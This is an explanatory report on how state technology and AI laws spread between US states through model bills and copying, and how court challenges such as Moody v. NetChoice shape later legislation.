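# How first state technology laws and their court challenges set templates for AI rules

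## How state laws spread, and how courts can stop them

American states write many of the rules for online services and artificial intelligence, and legislators often start from a law that another state has already passed. Companies and their trade associations challenge many of these laws in court, usually arguing that they restrict speech. Lawsuits are slow, so several states may have their own version of a law before the courts finish reviewing the first.

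California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 applies to online services that children are likely to use. Just Security's *States in the Vanguard* recounts that California drew on ideas from a British regulator and required companies to give children the highest level of privacy protection and to assess how their data practices might affect them. NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has since ruled on the act twice. It found both the duty to report on risks to children and several limits on the use of children's data likely unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina and Vermont passed design codes anyway. None is identical to California's,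 and California's losses in court may have changed what the later states wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* reported that New Hampshire legislators introduced another design code in early 2026.

### Why one state follows another

Political scientists call this process policy diffusion. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the usual definition, which is that diffusion occurs when a policy in one state affects the likelihood that another state will adopt it. If twenty states passed the same law in response to the same scandal, without influencing one another, that would not be diffusion. Gilardi's *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (2016) makes this point and adds that researchers can study why states abandon policies in the same way they study why states adopt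 them. Diffusion therefore also includes a state shelving a bill because a court has blocked its neighbor's law.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) identifies four ways policies can spread between governments: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. The paper studies antismoking rules in American cities, but the categories fit technology law well enough.

Learning occurs when policymakers adopt a policy because they think it has succeeded elsewhere. The success may be practical or political, such as a bill helping its sponsor win reelection. A possible example is Louisiana's 2022 law requiring pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Louisiana State Representative, the Honorable Laurie Schlegel*, the law's sponsor, Schlegel (2024), told the Supreme Court how it came about. Louisiana already had a digital driver's license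 app, and the app's makers said it could confirm that a person was over 18 without revealing a birthdate. Eighteen states followed in less than two years, which Schlegel attributes to the technology's success. However, she was advocating for a similar Texas law, and she allows that some legislators elsewhere may have had the idea independently.

States compete when they act to attract money or residents, or hold back for fear of losing them. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, promotes "right to compute" laws to legislators as a way to attract entrepreneurs and investors to their state. These laws require the government to justify any restriction on the use of computing, and Montana has enacted one. The pitch is evidence of what supporters think will persuade a legislature, but it does not establish that competition for investment persuaded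 Montana's.

Imitation is harder to identify. Shipan and Volden contrast it with learning. A child who sees someone touch a hot burner learns to avoid the burner, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. The imitator cares about who acted and thinks little about the result. The design codes may be an example, because legislators who followed California after the first injunction could not point to a record of success. But they may have read the rulings and tried to write a better law, which would be learning. Imitation often follows party lines, and *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) finds that party alignment has been the strongest predictor of diffusion since 2000. That makes Nebraska and South Carolina, which both have Republican governors, unexpected followers of California.

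Finally, coercion comes mostly from higher levels of government, which can attach conditions to grants or forbid lower levels to act. Shipan and Volden note that the tobacco industry sought state laws that would stop cities from passing stricter smoking rules. In technology policy, the nearest equivalent is federal pressure on state AI laws. In May 2025, the US House considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of state legislators was preparing a letter against it, and quoted a Virginia delegate who saw a concerted industry effort to halt state bills. The Senate removed the moratorium that July. The idea came back the following year, and Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* describes another letter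 from state lawmakers, against a federal bill that would override state AI legislation. Such a proposal has no legal force unless Congress passes it, but it can still give a state legislature a reason to wait.

Gilardi omits coercion from the list of mechanisms and treats federal influence separately. The four mechanisms also overlap in practice, and all of them may influence a single vote in a state legislature.

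### Model bills and how they travel

Some laws become templates by accident. A legislator in another state can copy Louisiana's statute even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022) explains that a model bill, by contrast, is written to be introduced in many states. Companies, advocacy groups, professional associations or legislators may write one.

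The best-known producer of model policies is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that brings state legislators together with corporate lobbyists. At its 2026 annual meeting, ALEC approved 74 model policies, 61 of them new. One, on AI in mental health, combines a transparency requirement, a liability standard, and a voluntary safe harbor for developers who follow certain practices.

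A 2019 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic traced how model bills move through statehouses and counted more than 10,000 near-copies over eight years, of which over 2,100 became law. Usually a lobbyist or an advocacy group brings the text to a sympathetic legislator, often after meeting at a conference. The legislator sends it to the legislature's drafting office to be put into the state's format. In Wisconsin in 2017, the Assembly speaker's office emailed the drafters a campus speech bill from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked them to draft it "as stated." The sponsor then looks for cosponsors. In Pennsylvania, House members do this with short memos that leave out the bill's wording and its author, and one representative learned from the reporters that he had signed on to 72 copied bills. At the hearing, the sponsor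 may rely on an expert witness from the group that wrote the model bill.

Comparing a bill's text with model legislation is better evidence of where the bill came from than its sponsor's recollection. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors. About half knew they had sponsored model legislation, while 20 either did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill. Five insisted the work was their own, although several passages matched a model almost word for word.

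Legislators also circulate drafts among themselves. Until February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, convened a bipartisan group of over 200 state lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Members of the group announced in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that they would release draft model bills for the 2025 sessions and take comments on them. They added that one member's model bill did not imply the others' endorsement.

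A state that adopts another state's policy can change it. The Center for the Study of Federalism calls this reinvention, and notes that later adopters may want to fit a policy to local conditions or improve on the original. For example, ALEC's *Communications and Technology* presents New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill, HB 1124, as similar to Montana's law and as building on ALEC's own model, but the New Hampshire text bases the right on that state's constitutional guarantee of property. Laws based on the same model can therefore differ in ways that matter to a judge.

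### The course of a lawsuit

The plaintiff in these cases is usually a trade association, sometimes joined by a company, a user or a civil liberties group. Because states are immune from most suits in federal court, the plaintiff usually sues the official who would enforce the law, normally the attorney general. Laws that only private citizens can enforce are harder to challenge, since there is no obvious official for the court to restrain. The plaintiff need not wait for a fine, and many suits begin before the law takes effect. Just Security notes that NetChoice and a second trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued immediately after Florida and Texas passed their laws on content moderation. Besides free speech, their claims involved equal protection, due process and the federal liability shield for online services.

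A full trial can take years, so the plaintiff asks at once for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the plaintiff must show four things: that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. In speech cases the first factor tends to decide the others, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. A judge who grants the injunction has found only that the law is likely unconstitutional, and the state may still win, though news reports often say that the court "struck down" the law.

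If the judge grants the injunction, the state can appeal and ask the appeals court for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. The state can then enforce the law even though the trial judge considered it probably unconstitutional. In Florida, a trial judge blocked a law that keeps children under 14 off certain social media platforms. A divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, stayed that order because it thought Florida would probably win. An appeals court also stayed an injunction against a parental consent law in Mississippi, and the Supreme Court left the stay in place. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with that outcome, although he wrote that the challengers were likely to succeed on their First Amendment claims.

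Three judges normally then hear the appeal itself. They can affirm the injunction, narrow it, reverse it, or return the case for more fact-finding, as the Supreme Court did with the Florida and Texas laws in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). If the meaning of the state law is unclear, a federal court can ask the state's highest court to interpret it. The Congressional Research Service found that most appeals over minors' access to social media were still undecided in August 2026.

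An injunction against a state law restrains the officials who are parties to the case, so an identical law in another state stays enforceable until someone challenges it. The injunction may not protect every company in the first state either. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges probably lack the power to issue orders broader than the plaintiffs need, so an injunction won by a trade association may cover only its members. A trial judge's opinion sets no binding precedent. An appeals court's precedent binds the federal trial courts in its circuit, and judges elsewhere may choose to follow it, but only the Supreme Court can settle a federal question for the whole country.

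Courts can reach different conclusions about similar wording. A trial court in Utah held that the state's law was content based because it defined social media as services that let users "interact socially," so the strictest constitutional test applied. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed when it considered a similar definition in Florida. That ruling offers some reassurance to legislators in Georgia, which is also in the Eleventh Circuit, but legislators in Ohio, which is outside it, can't be sure which view their courts would take.

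Legal fees give a state another reason to change a law after an injunction. A plaintiff who wins a civil rights case can normally recover legal fees from the state, but in Lackey v. Stinnie (2025) the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has won only a preliminary injunction before the case becomes moot cannot. A state may therefore avoid paying those fees if it repeals or rewrites its law early enough to make the case moot.

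### The legal tests

Most of these cases depend on the First Amendment, which limits laws that restrict or compel speech. The Supreme Court has held that the amendment protects social media users and can also protect a platform's choices about which posts to display. When a law affects protected speech, a court has to decide how strict a test the law must pass.

That depends largely on whether the law is content based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A content-neutral law applies regardless of what the speech says. A definition that its drafters thought harmless can make a law content based. Virginia limited minors' time on social media but exempted sites that consist mainly of news, sports or entertainment, and a trial court held that these exemptions made the law content based.

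Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law. They presume the law unconstitutional unless the state proves that it serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve that interest. ALEC describes the test in New Hampshire's HB 1124 in nearly the same terms, so the bill would extend a test for censorship to the regulation of computers.

Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws. The law must serve an important state interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Courts apply a similar test to most limits on commercial speech, such as advertising.

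Courts apply a more lenient standard to some required disclosures. It is named after Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, and covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services. Courts uphold such a requirement if it reasonably relates to a legitimate state interest and is not unduly burdensome. They have accepted a duty to publish existing terms of service under this standard, but have been much less willing to accept a duty to give opinions about harmful content.

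The plaintiff also chooses whether to bring a facial challenge, to invalidate the whole law, or an as-applied challenge, to protect only particular speech or conduct. In a First Amendment case, a plaintiff bringing a facial challenge must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. This requires evidence about every kind of service the law covers, and some plaintiffs have lost because they lacked it.

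Courts can also block a law for being too vague, meaning that people cannot tell what it forbids. They are especially wary when the uncertainty might deter people from lawful speech. The Ninth Circuit found this problem in California's design code, which barred uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child without explaining what that meant.

Federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law, however reasonable, where Congress says so, where the two conflict, or where federal regulation leaves no room for the states. In internet cases the main federal statute is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply and overrides inconsistent state laws. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, relied on Section 230 to block a Texas requirement that platforms filter harmful material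 for minors.

The last common argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not favor local businesses or unduly restrict trade across state lines. Plaintiffs often argue that a state's internet law in effect regulates conduct in other states. Judges have not yet addressed this argument in most of the platform cases.

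### When is a court the cause?

The reason a court blocks a law affects what a later state can do about it. If the problem is an exemption for news sites, the later state can delete the exemption. If a provision conflicts with Section 230, a better definition will not help, and the state can only drop the provision or hope that Congress amends Section 230. Some laws are defective in their whole purpose, and other states can copy little from them.

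Later states may copy a law as it stood, redraft it or drop it, and it is difficult to tell whether a court was the reason. Most bills die in any case, and one that dies after an injunction may have died because of a veto threat, lobbying, the cost of enforcement or the prospect of federal preemption, so its failure is weak evidence of a court's influence. A pending case does not always discourage lawmakers either. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouses Eye Texas Porn Age-Check Case As They Push New Bills* (2025) found lawmakers in more than a dozen states introducing age-check bills while the Supreme Court was still considering the Texas law, and described supporters as encouraged by the oral argument. The most convincing sign of a court's influence is a change in wording that answers a particular objection in a ruling, especially if the sponsor says that this was the purpose.

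## What studies have measured about copying between states, including AI bills

When two states have similar laws, one may have copied the other, both may have used the same model bill, or both may have reacted separately to the same problem. To tell these apart, researchers mainly use event history analysis, which examines when each state adopted a policy, and text comparison, which measures how much wording the laws share. Political scientists developed both methods on older subjects such as lotteries and abortion, and have only recently applied them to AI.

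### When states adopt

*The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969) ranked the states by how quickly they adopted new programs. Walker collected the dates on which legislatures had enacted 88 programs, from highway departments to civil rights laws, each of which at least twenty states had adopted before 1965. For each program, he scored a state by the share of time between the first and last adoptions that had passed when it acted, so a state that acted ten years into a twenty-year spread scored 0.5. He averaged each state's scores and subtracted the result from 1, so higher numbers meant faster adoption. New York came first with 0.656, California third with 0.604 and Mississippi last with 0.298. Large, wealthy and industrial states were generally faster, although Mississippi was the first to adopt a general sales tax.

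A ranking like this cannot show whether other states follow the fast ones. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) offered a way to test for that. Researchers at the time explained why a state adopted a policy either by conditions inside the state or by the example of its neighbors. Berry and Berry combined both explanations in one statistical model of state lotteries and found support for both.

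Their method, event history analysis, uses one observation for each state in each year. A state stays in the data until it adopts the policy and then drops out. The aim is to estimate the hazard, h, which is the probability that a state adopts in a given year if it has not done so already. A common version of the model is:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + bX + cN

Here X stands for conditions inside the state, such as income or party control, and N for earlier adoptions by its neighbors or by other states that resemble it. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. If c is clearly above zero, states tend to adopt after their neighbors or similar states have, even when income and party control are the same. Researchers count that as evidence of influence.

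Neighboring states may have something else in common that the model leaves out, so similar laws do not prove that one state copied another. DellaVigna and Kim give the example of a lobbyist who works in several states. National events, such as the release of ChatGPT, cause a similar problem.

Shipan and Volden used the method to look for each of their four mechanisms separately, with a different measure for each. They studied three kinds of smoking restriction in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city had already adopted the rule. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities were better at learning and less inclined to imitate. But the measures are indirect. A small city that follows a large one may be imitating it, but it may also have looked at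 the results there.

DellaVigna and Kim's study is much broader, covering 602 state laws adopted from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, they took the 15 states most like it in some respect and checked whether more of them had adopted it than chance would predict. For party control, they instead used all the states with the same kind of government. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 16 states have adopted a law. Chance alone would put about five of them among the 15 nearest states. If five are there, the score for geography is 0.01, and if ten are, it is 0.998.

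In the 1970s, geography was the best predictor of which state would adopt a law next. Its coefficient, the c in the formula, was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for similarity in how states voted for president. By the 2010s, the coefficient for geography had barely changed, at 0.42, but the one for voting had risen to 0.48. The coefficient for party control was 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. If a state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, raising its party control score from 0 to 1 increases that chance to about 9 percent. The same rise in its geography score increases it to a little over 7 percent.

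DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary law that California passes in 2000. With the coefficients from the 1990s, the law spreads mainly through the West. With those from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and is less likely than before to reach Utah or Arizona.

Party can affect which laws states pass even when they don't copy one another, though. In the 2000s and 2010s, a state that moved from divided government to single-party control became more likely to enact that party's laws. If several states come under the same party's control in the same election, they could all pass similar laws independently. The data include each law's date but not its text, so they can't show whether states copied one another.

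### Comparing the wording

Sometimes a law's text clearly shows that it was copied. Walker recounts that twenty states followed a 1931 California fair trade law word for word or with minor changes, and that ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors in it. After someone noticed the errors, seventeen states instead copied Arkansas's version, which came from a model by the National Association of Retail Druggists.

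Few laws contain such convenient errors, so researchers measure the overlap. A common measure is cosine similarity. A computer counts how often each word occurs in two texts, A and B, and calculates:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times that word i occurs in each text. The result runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

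The phrases "a platform shall verify age" and "a platform shall estimate age" each have five words and share four, so the top of the fraction is 4. Each square root is √5, so the bottom is 5 and the score is 4/5, or 0.8. (Researchers usually delete very common words first. Without "a," the score would be 3/4.) The score is high, but the legal difference is large. A duty to verify age may force adults to show identification before they can read or watch something lawful, while a platform might estimate age from information it already has. A court asking whether the state could have used a less restrictive means would care more about the verb than about the four shared words. The measure also ignores word order, so "the parent may sue the platform" and "the platform may sue the parent" score 1, the same as identical phrases.

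*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) gives Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law, on the use of deadly force in self-defense, a score of 88 out of 100 for similarity to Florida's 2005 law. Yet Oklahoma extended the legal protection to people who use deadly force at work, which changes who might go to prison.

The researchers mainly wanted to know which legislatures copy most. They gathered nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They gave each law its highest score against any earlier state's law on the subject and treated that state as the likely source. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more. On an index that combines staff, session length and pay, New Hampshire ranks last and California first, and the predicted score for a New Hampshire law is 20.7 points higher than for a Californian one. With a second index, the gap is about 14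 points. Staff budgets seemed to matter most, although that result did not hold up in a further statistical test. Scores were also about nine points higher where an interest group had written a model bill, and they rose as more states adopted a policy.

A legislature without the staff to rewrite a bill may also lack the staff to check it, which matters if the law ends up in court. Hansen and colleagues cite a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill.

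### Courts and failed policies

Hinkle (2015), in *Into the Words*, used both methods to find out whether court rulings affect copying. She collected every state law on six kinds of abortion regulation from 1973 to 2010 and every federal appellate ruling on whether those laws were constitutional. She then used plagiarism software to calculate how much of each new law's wording came from earlier ones.

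Court approval had a small effect on whether states adopted a law and a larger one on what they wrote. Hinkle (2016), in *How states learn from the success or failure of other states' laws*, estimates that a state has a 1.5 percent chance of adopting a given type of law in a given year if no court has ruled, and a 1.9 percent chance if the Supreme Court has upheld another state's law. That is an increase of 27 percent, but only 0.4 percentage points. Ordinarily, about 3 percent of a new law's text came from an earlier law. The share was 7 percent if the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law, and 21.1 percent if the federal appeals court covering the adopting state had upheld it. That court's precedents apply in the state, so a legislator who reuses the approved wording takes little risk.

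A ruling that a law is unconstitutional can reduce the probability of its adoption elsewhere by up to 28 percent in relative terms, according to *Into the Words*.

These percentages probably don't carry over to technology laws. Hinkle counted appellate rulings on whether a law was constitutional, whereas many rulings on technology laws are preliminary orders from trial judges. Abortion was also unusual because some legislators passed restrictions hoping the Supreme Court would use a challenge to change its precedents, so a defeat in a lower court would not have discouraged them. The pattern in the wording seems more likely to carry over. Legislators in any field have reason to reuse text that their own appeals court has approved, so a technology law that survives an appeal should attract closer copies than one no court has reviewed.

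Measures of text overlap are less helpful after a law is defeated in court. A later bill may score low because a legislator studied the ruling and fixed the law, or because the legislator started from a different idea, and someone has to read both texts to find out which.

In *Failures*, Volden (2016) looked at pairs of states that had the same welfare-to-work policy between 1997 and 2002 to see whether one state dropped the policy after it failed in the other. A policy counted as a failure if it did not get welfare recipients into jobs, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty. When a policy failed in one state, the other became much more likely to abandon it, especially if the two were ideologically similar and the second had a professional legislature. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, when policies failed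 in liberal states, conservative states did not abandon them at a significant rate.

Volden uses "failure" to mean poor results, and a law that a judge blocks before it takes effect has no results. Legislators elsewhere learn that the law is legally risky, but not whether it would have protected anyone. A supporter can still argue that the policy was sound and only the drafting was flawed. Volden's finding about ideology may apply more directly. If it does, a Republican legislature would take more notice of a ruling against Florida or Texas than of one against California, even if the legal problem were the same.

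### AI bills

Some scholars expect AI regulation in California to prompt similar laws elsewhere, which they call the "California effect." The number of bills seems at first to fit this expectation. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, counted 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. All 50 states and Washington, D.C., had bills on deepfakes or other AI-generated content.

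However, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, compared the wording of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found little copying between states. The text that states did copy was mostly definitions. Bills within the same state often repeated one another, which may partly be routine, since a sponsor can reintroduce a failed bill the next year or have a colleague file the same text in the other chamber. Copied definitions can still matter in court. In the Utah and Virginia social media cases, the wording of definitions and exemptions decided which legal test applied.

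Pham and colleagues, who work at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), looked for copying from three model bills. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one from ALEC, and one reportedly from Workday, which sells human resources software. The researchers compared each bill's sentences of at least ten words with the models. They counted a bill as highly similar if ten or more sentences in a model had a match of at least 80 percent. Twelve bills, five of them in Congress, were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee model, nine to Workday's, and four to ALEC's. That makes at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total.

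The true amount of copying is probably higher, because the researchers checked the full set of bills against only these three models. A bill that borrowed a few definitions would also fall well short of the ten-sentence threshold. An earlier news investigation had found similarities between the Workday model and six state bills, including Connecticut's SB 2, but SB 2 did not meet the study's threshold. Pham and colleagues did find an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed.

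The dates of adoption also give little support to contagion. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) ran an event history analysis of AI laws in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. State legislatures considered 181 AI bills between 2018 and 2022 and enacted 27. The researchers found no significant sign that a state was more likely to pass an AI law after a neighbor or an ideologically similar state had. Conditions within a state mattered more. States passed fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high, perhaps because legislators feared that voters would associate AI with lost jobs. Full Democratic control made a law somewhat more likely, but the evidence was weaker.

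This is not a strong test of copying, though. It treats every AI law as the same policy, whether the law sets up a study committee or restricts the software employers use to pick applicants. A particular law could have spread from one state to the next without affecting the result, and a pattern is hard to find in only 27 enactments.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, also explain AI legislation by conditions inside each state. Writing for the Brookings Institution, they examined 385 bills and found two combinations of traits among the most active states. Some had young populations and Democratic-leaning voters, and others had high incomes and a Democratic governor. Older, poorer and Republican-leaning states were less active. The study did not measure copying, but its findings are compatible with a good deal of it. If Democratic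 states copy mainly from other Democratic states, as DellaVigna and Kim's results suggest they might, AI bills would cluster in the same places.

School guidance shows copying more directly, because education departments often name their sources. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) read the AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued for schools. They found 61 citations of one state by another, mostly of a few states that published early, such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. In only eight of these did a state take something specific from the other, as when North Dakota built on North Carolina's timetable for introducing AI. The other 53 were references or links to further reading.

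Much of the shared text came from outside government. TeachAI, an education initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped launch, appears as a source in 28 of the 36 documents. Wyoming's guidance reproduces TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. States in the same region were no more alike in their sources than states in different regions. Looking only for copying between states would therefore miss an important reason these documents resemble each other. However, agencies may copy more freely than legislators do, because guidance isn't binding and they can publish it without winning a vote.

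The accounts differ partly because the researchers counted different things. AI bills have spread quickly when counted by subject, but that alone does not show that states influenced one another. Comparing the wording of bills is a stricter test, but it can miss influence when a legislator takes an idea from another state and has a new bill written that shares only a few phrases with the original.

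Hansen and colleagues found that copying increases as a policy gets older and more states adopt it. They studied laws that passed, whereas most of the AI research covers introduced bills. The AI data also largely omit the chatbot and frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026. For the period they cover, the data support a modest version of the contagion claim, in which topics and definitions spread between states but whole bills seldom did.

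### Who writes the AI templates

ALEC finalized its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024, and the four bills that resemble it came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. None of those states had a bill resembling the other two model bills.

ALEC sometimes bases its model bills on existing state laws. It drew its right-to-compute model, the one behind New Hampshire's HB 1124, from an act Montana had already passed. If HB 1124 shares a sentence with Montana's act, a similarity score can't show whether the sentence came directly from Montana or through ALEC. Hansen and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a state that appears to borrow from its neighbor may be borrowing indirectly from an interest group.

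Drafts that legislators share among themselves are harder to trace. The ACLU and Brown researchers used three models, none of them drafts from the multistate group behind Colorado's law on AI discrimination, so their count would leave out any copying through that group.

The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organization, released its model in December 2023 as the Online Civil Rights Act. Its closest match is the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its title on data security. The ACLU, which employed some of the researchers, endorsed that bill and so had a stake in one of the models, but the researchers applied the same counting rule to all three. Their figures also include four similar bills from 2023, and the committee released its model too late to influence the original versions of nearly all of them. The model may have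 reused language already in circulation.

Workday's template was popular for a shorter time. Three bills resembled it in 2023 and five in 2024, but only one did in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocacy groups may partly explain the drop. If they are right, publicity helped turn legislators away from the template without a court challenge.

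## The Florida and Texas laws on content moderation

Content moderation is how a platform decides which users' posts to remove, label, promote or push down the page. In 2021, the Republican-led legislatures of Florida and Texas passed laws to restrict it because they believed large social media companies were biased against conservatives. A court order has blocked most of Florida's restrictions since that year. Legislators in at least four other states introduced versions of these laws in 2023, but none of those bills became law.

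### What the laws required

Florida's SB 7072 applies to online services with over $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. Its broad definition of a social media platform includes search engines. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) sets out the main restrictions. A platform may not demote posts by or about political candidates, or act against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes, and it must apply its rules consistently. If it removes or alters a post, it must send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days and explain how it found the post. The law also forbids platforms to ban candidates and limits how often they can change their rules. NetChoice objected that the law exempted companies that own theme parks, such as Disney.

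Texas's HB 20 covers social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. With some exceptions, it bars them from "censoring" users or their posts because of viewpoint. Censoring includes blocking, removing, demonetizing or making a post less visible. A platform can still exclude a whole subject. The state's solicitor general told the justices that a platform could delete every post about Al-Qaeda but could not delete only the favorable ones. Platforms must also give a reason when they remove a post and deal with any appeal within 14 days.

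### The appeals courts disagree

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) sued Florida on May 27, 2021. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction on June 30, the day before the law was due to take effect. Another judge blocked the Texas law later that year. Both judges thought the laws interfered with the platforms' editorial judgment.

In May 2022, the Eleventh Circuit upheld most of the Florida injunction. It reasoned that a platform that removes or demotes a post is judging what is worth publishing, and that a state has no legitimate interest in tilting public debate to offset private "censorship." Florida had argued that platforms were common carriers, businesses that must carry anyone's messages, as telephone companies do. The court rejected this argument because platforms have always made users accept their rules, according to the digital rights group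 EFF (2022).

The court also thought the duty to explain each removal would probably fail even the lenient Zauderer standard, since a large platform makes millions of such decisions a day. But it let Florida enforce some milder duties, including publishing moderation standards and telling users when those standards change.

The Fifth Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the Texas law. It held that content moderation is "not speech" and that, even if it were, the state could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. The court did not consider the duty to explain removals a great burden, because platforms already had a complaints process and would only need to expand it. The Supreme Court took both cases to resolve the conflict.

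### What the Supreme Court decided

On July 1, 2024, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside both appeals court rulings. The trade groups had brought facial challenges, but everyone involved had argued mainly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Court held that lower courts must first determine everything each law covers, including whether it affects how Gmail filters email, how Etsy displays customer reviews, or how Uber runs its service. For each application, they must then ask whether the law interferes with editorial choices, which may include arranging a feed but not delivering a private message, or whether the duty to explain unduly burdens speech. Finally, they must weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones.

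NetChoice described the decision as a win on its core arguments. Iorio (2024), in *Far From a Punt, SCOTUS’s NetChoice Decision Crushes Big Tech’s Big Litigation*, called it a huge blow to the industry's strategy of attacking whole laws before anyone has enforced them. Iorio works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had supported California against NetChoice in the design code case. The Ninth Circuit later gave each side some support in that case. It said it lacked the information to decide whether the code's definition of covered services made the whole law invalid, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it found several individual provisions likely unconstitutional.

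NetChoice welcomed the part of the ruling about the feeds themselves. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the Fifth Circuit had misunderstood the First Amendment and would repeat the mistake unless the Court corrected it. She relied on older cases about people who select other people's speech. In 1974, the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they criticized. In 1995, it had held that Massachusetts could not force the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to include a gay pride group. But it had also held that law schools had to admit military recruiters, because a school isn't expressing anything when it hosts job interviews.

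Kagan thought the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube resembled the newspaper and the parade. Both companies publish and enforce standards on what they disfavor. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed. The platforms accept most posts, but this made no difference because the parade organizers had also let in almost everyone.

Texas wanted its law to correct the balance of views on the platforms, and the majority held that a government may not change private speech for that purpose. The law would therefore probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, at least as applied to these feeds. Because the problem is the law's purpose, legislators in other states could not fix it by rewriting a definition.

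Five justices joined this analysis of the feeds. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed only with the decision to send the cases back. According to The Daily Signal, he wanted platforms to prove that they select and edit posts rather than just host them.

### Florida's case after *Moody*

Justice Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately that the trade groups would do better to challenge the laws only as applied to particular functions, such as Facebook's feed. According to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, the groups added a claim in Florida that November challenging the law as applied to their members' websites when those sites curate other people's posts.

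In June 2026, the trial judge declined to decide the case without a trial. He wrote in the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026) that the provisions the Eleventh Circuit had rejected were unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications. But the groups' new claim concerned a whole class of websites, so he held that they had to meet the facial standard for all of them, and the evidence was still in dispute. He had already ruled that the law reaches beyond social media as people normally understand it. After *Moody*, that breadth can help a state, because every harmless application counts in the law's favor.

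The judge also criticized the law's drafting. It bars platforms from using algorithms to place a candidate's posts "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position" than others. Every post in a feed is above or below another, so a platform could comply only by shutting down. Florida replied that the provision requires chronological order, but the text does not require that. Another state could easily fix this wording, but the law's purpose would still be a problem.

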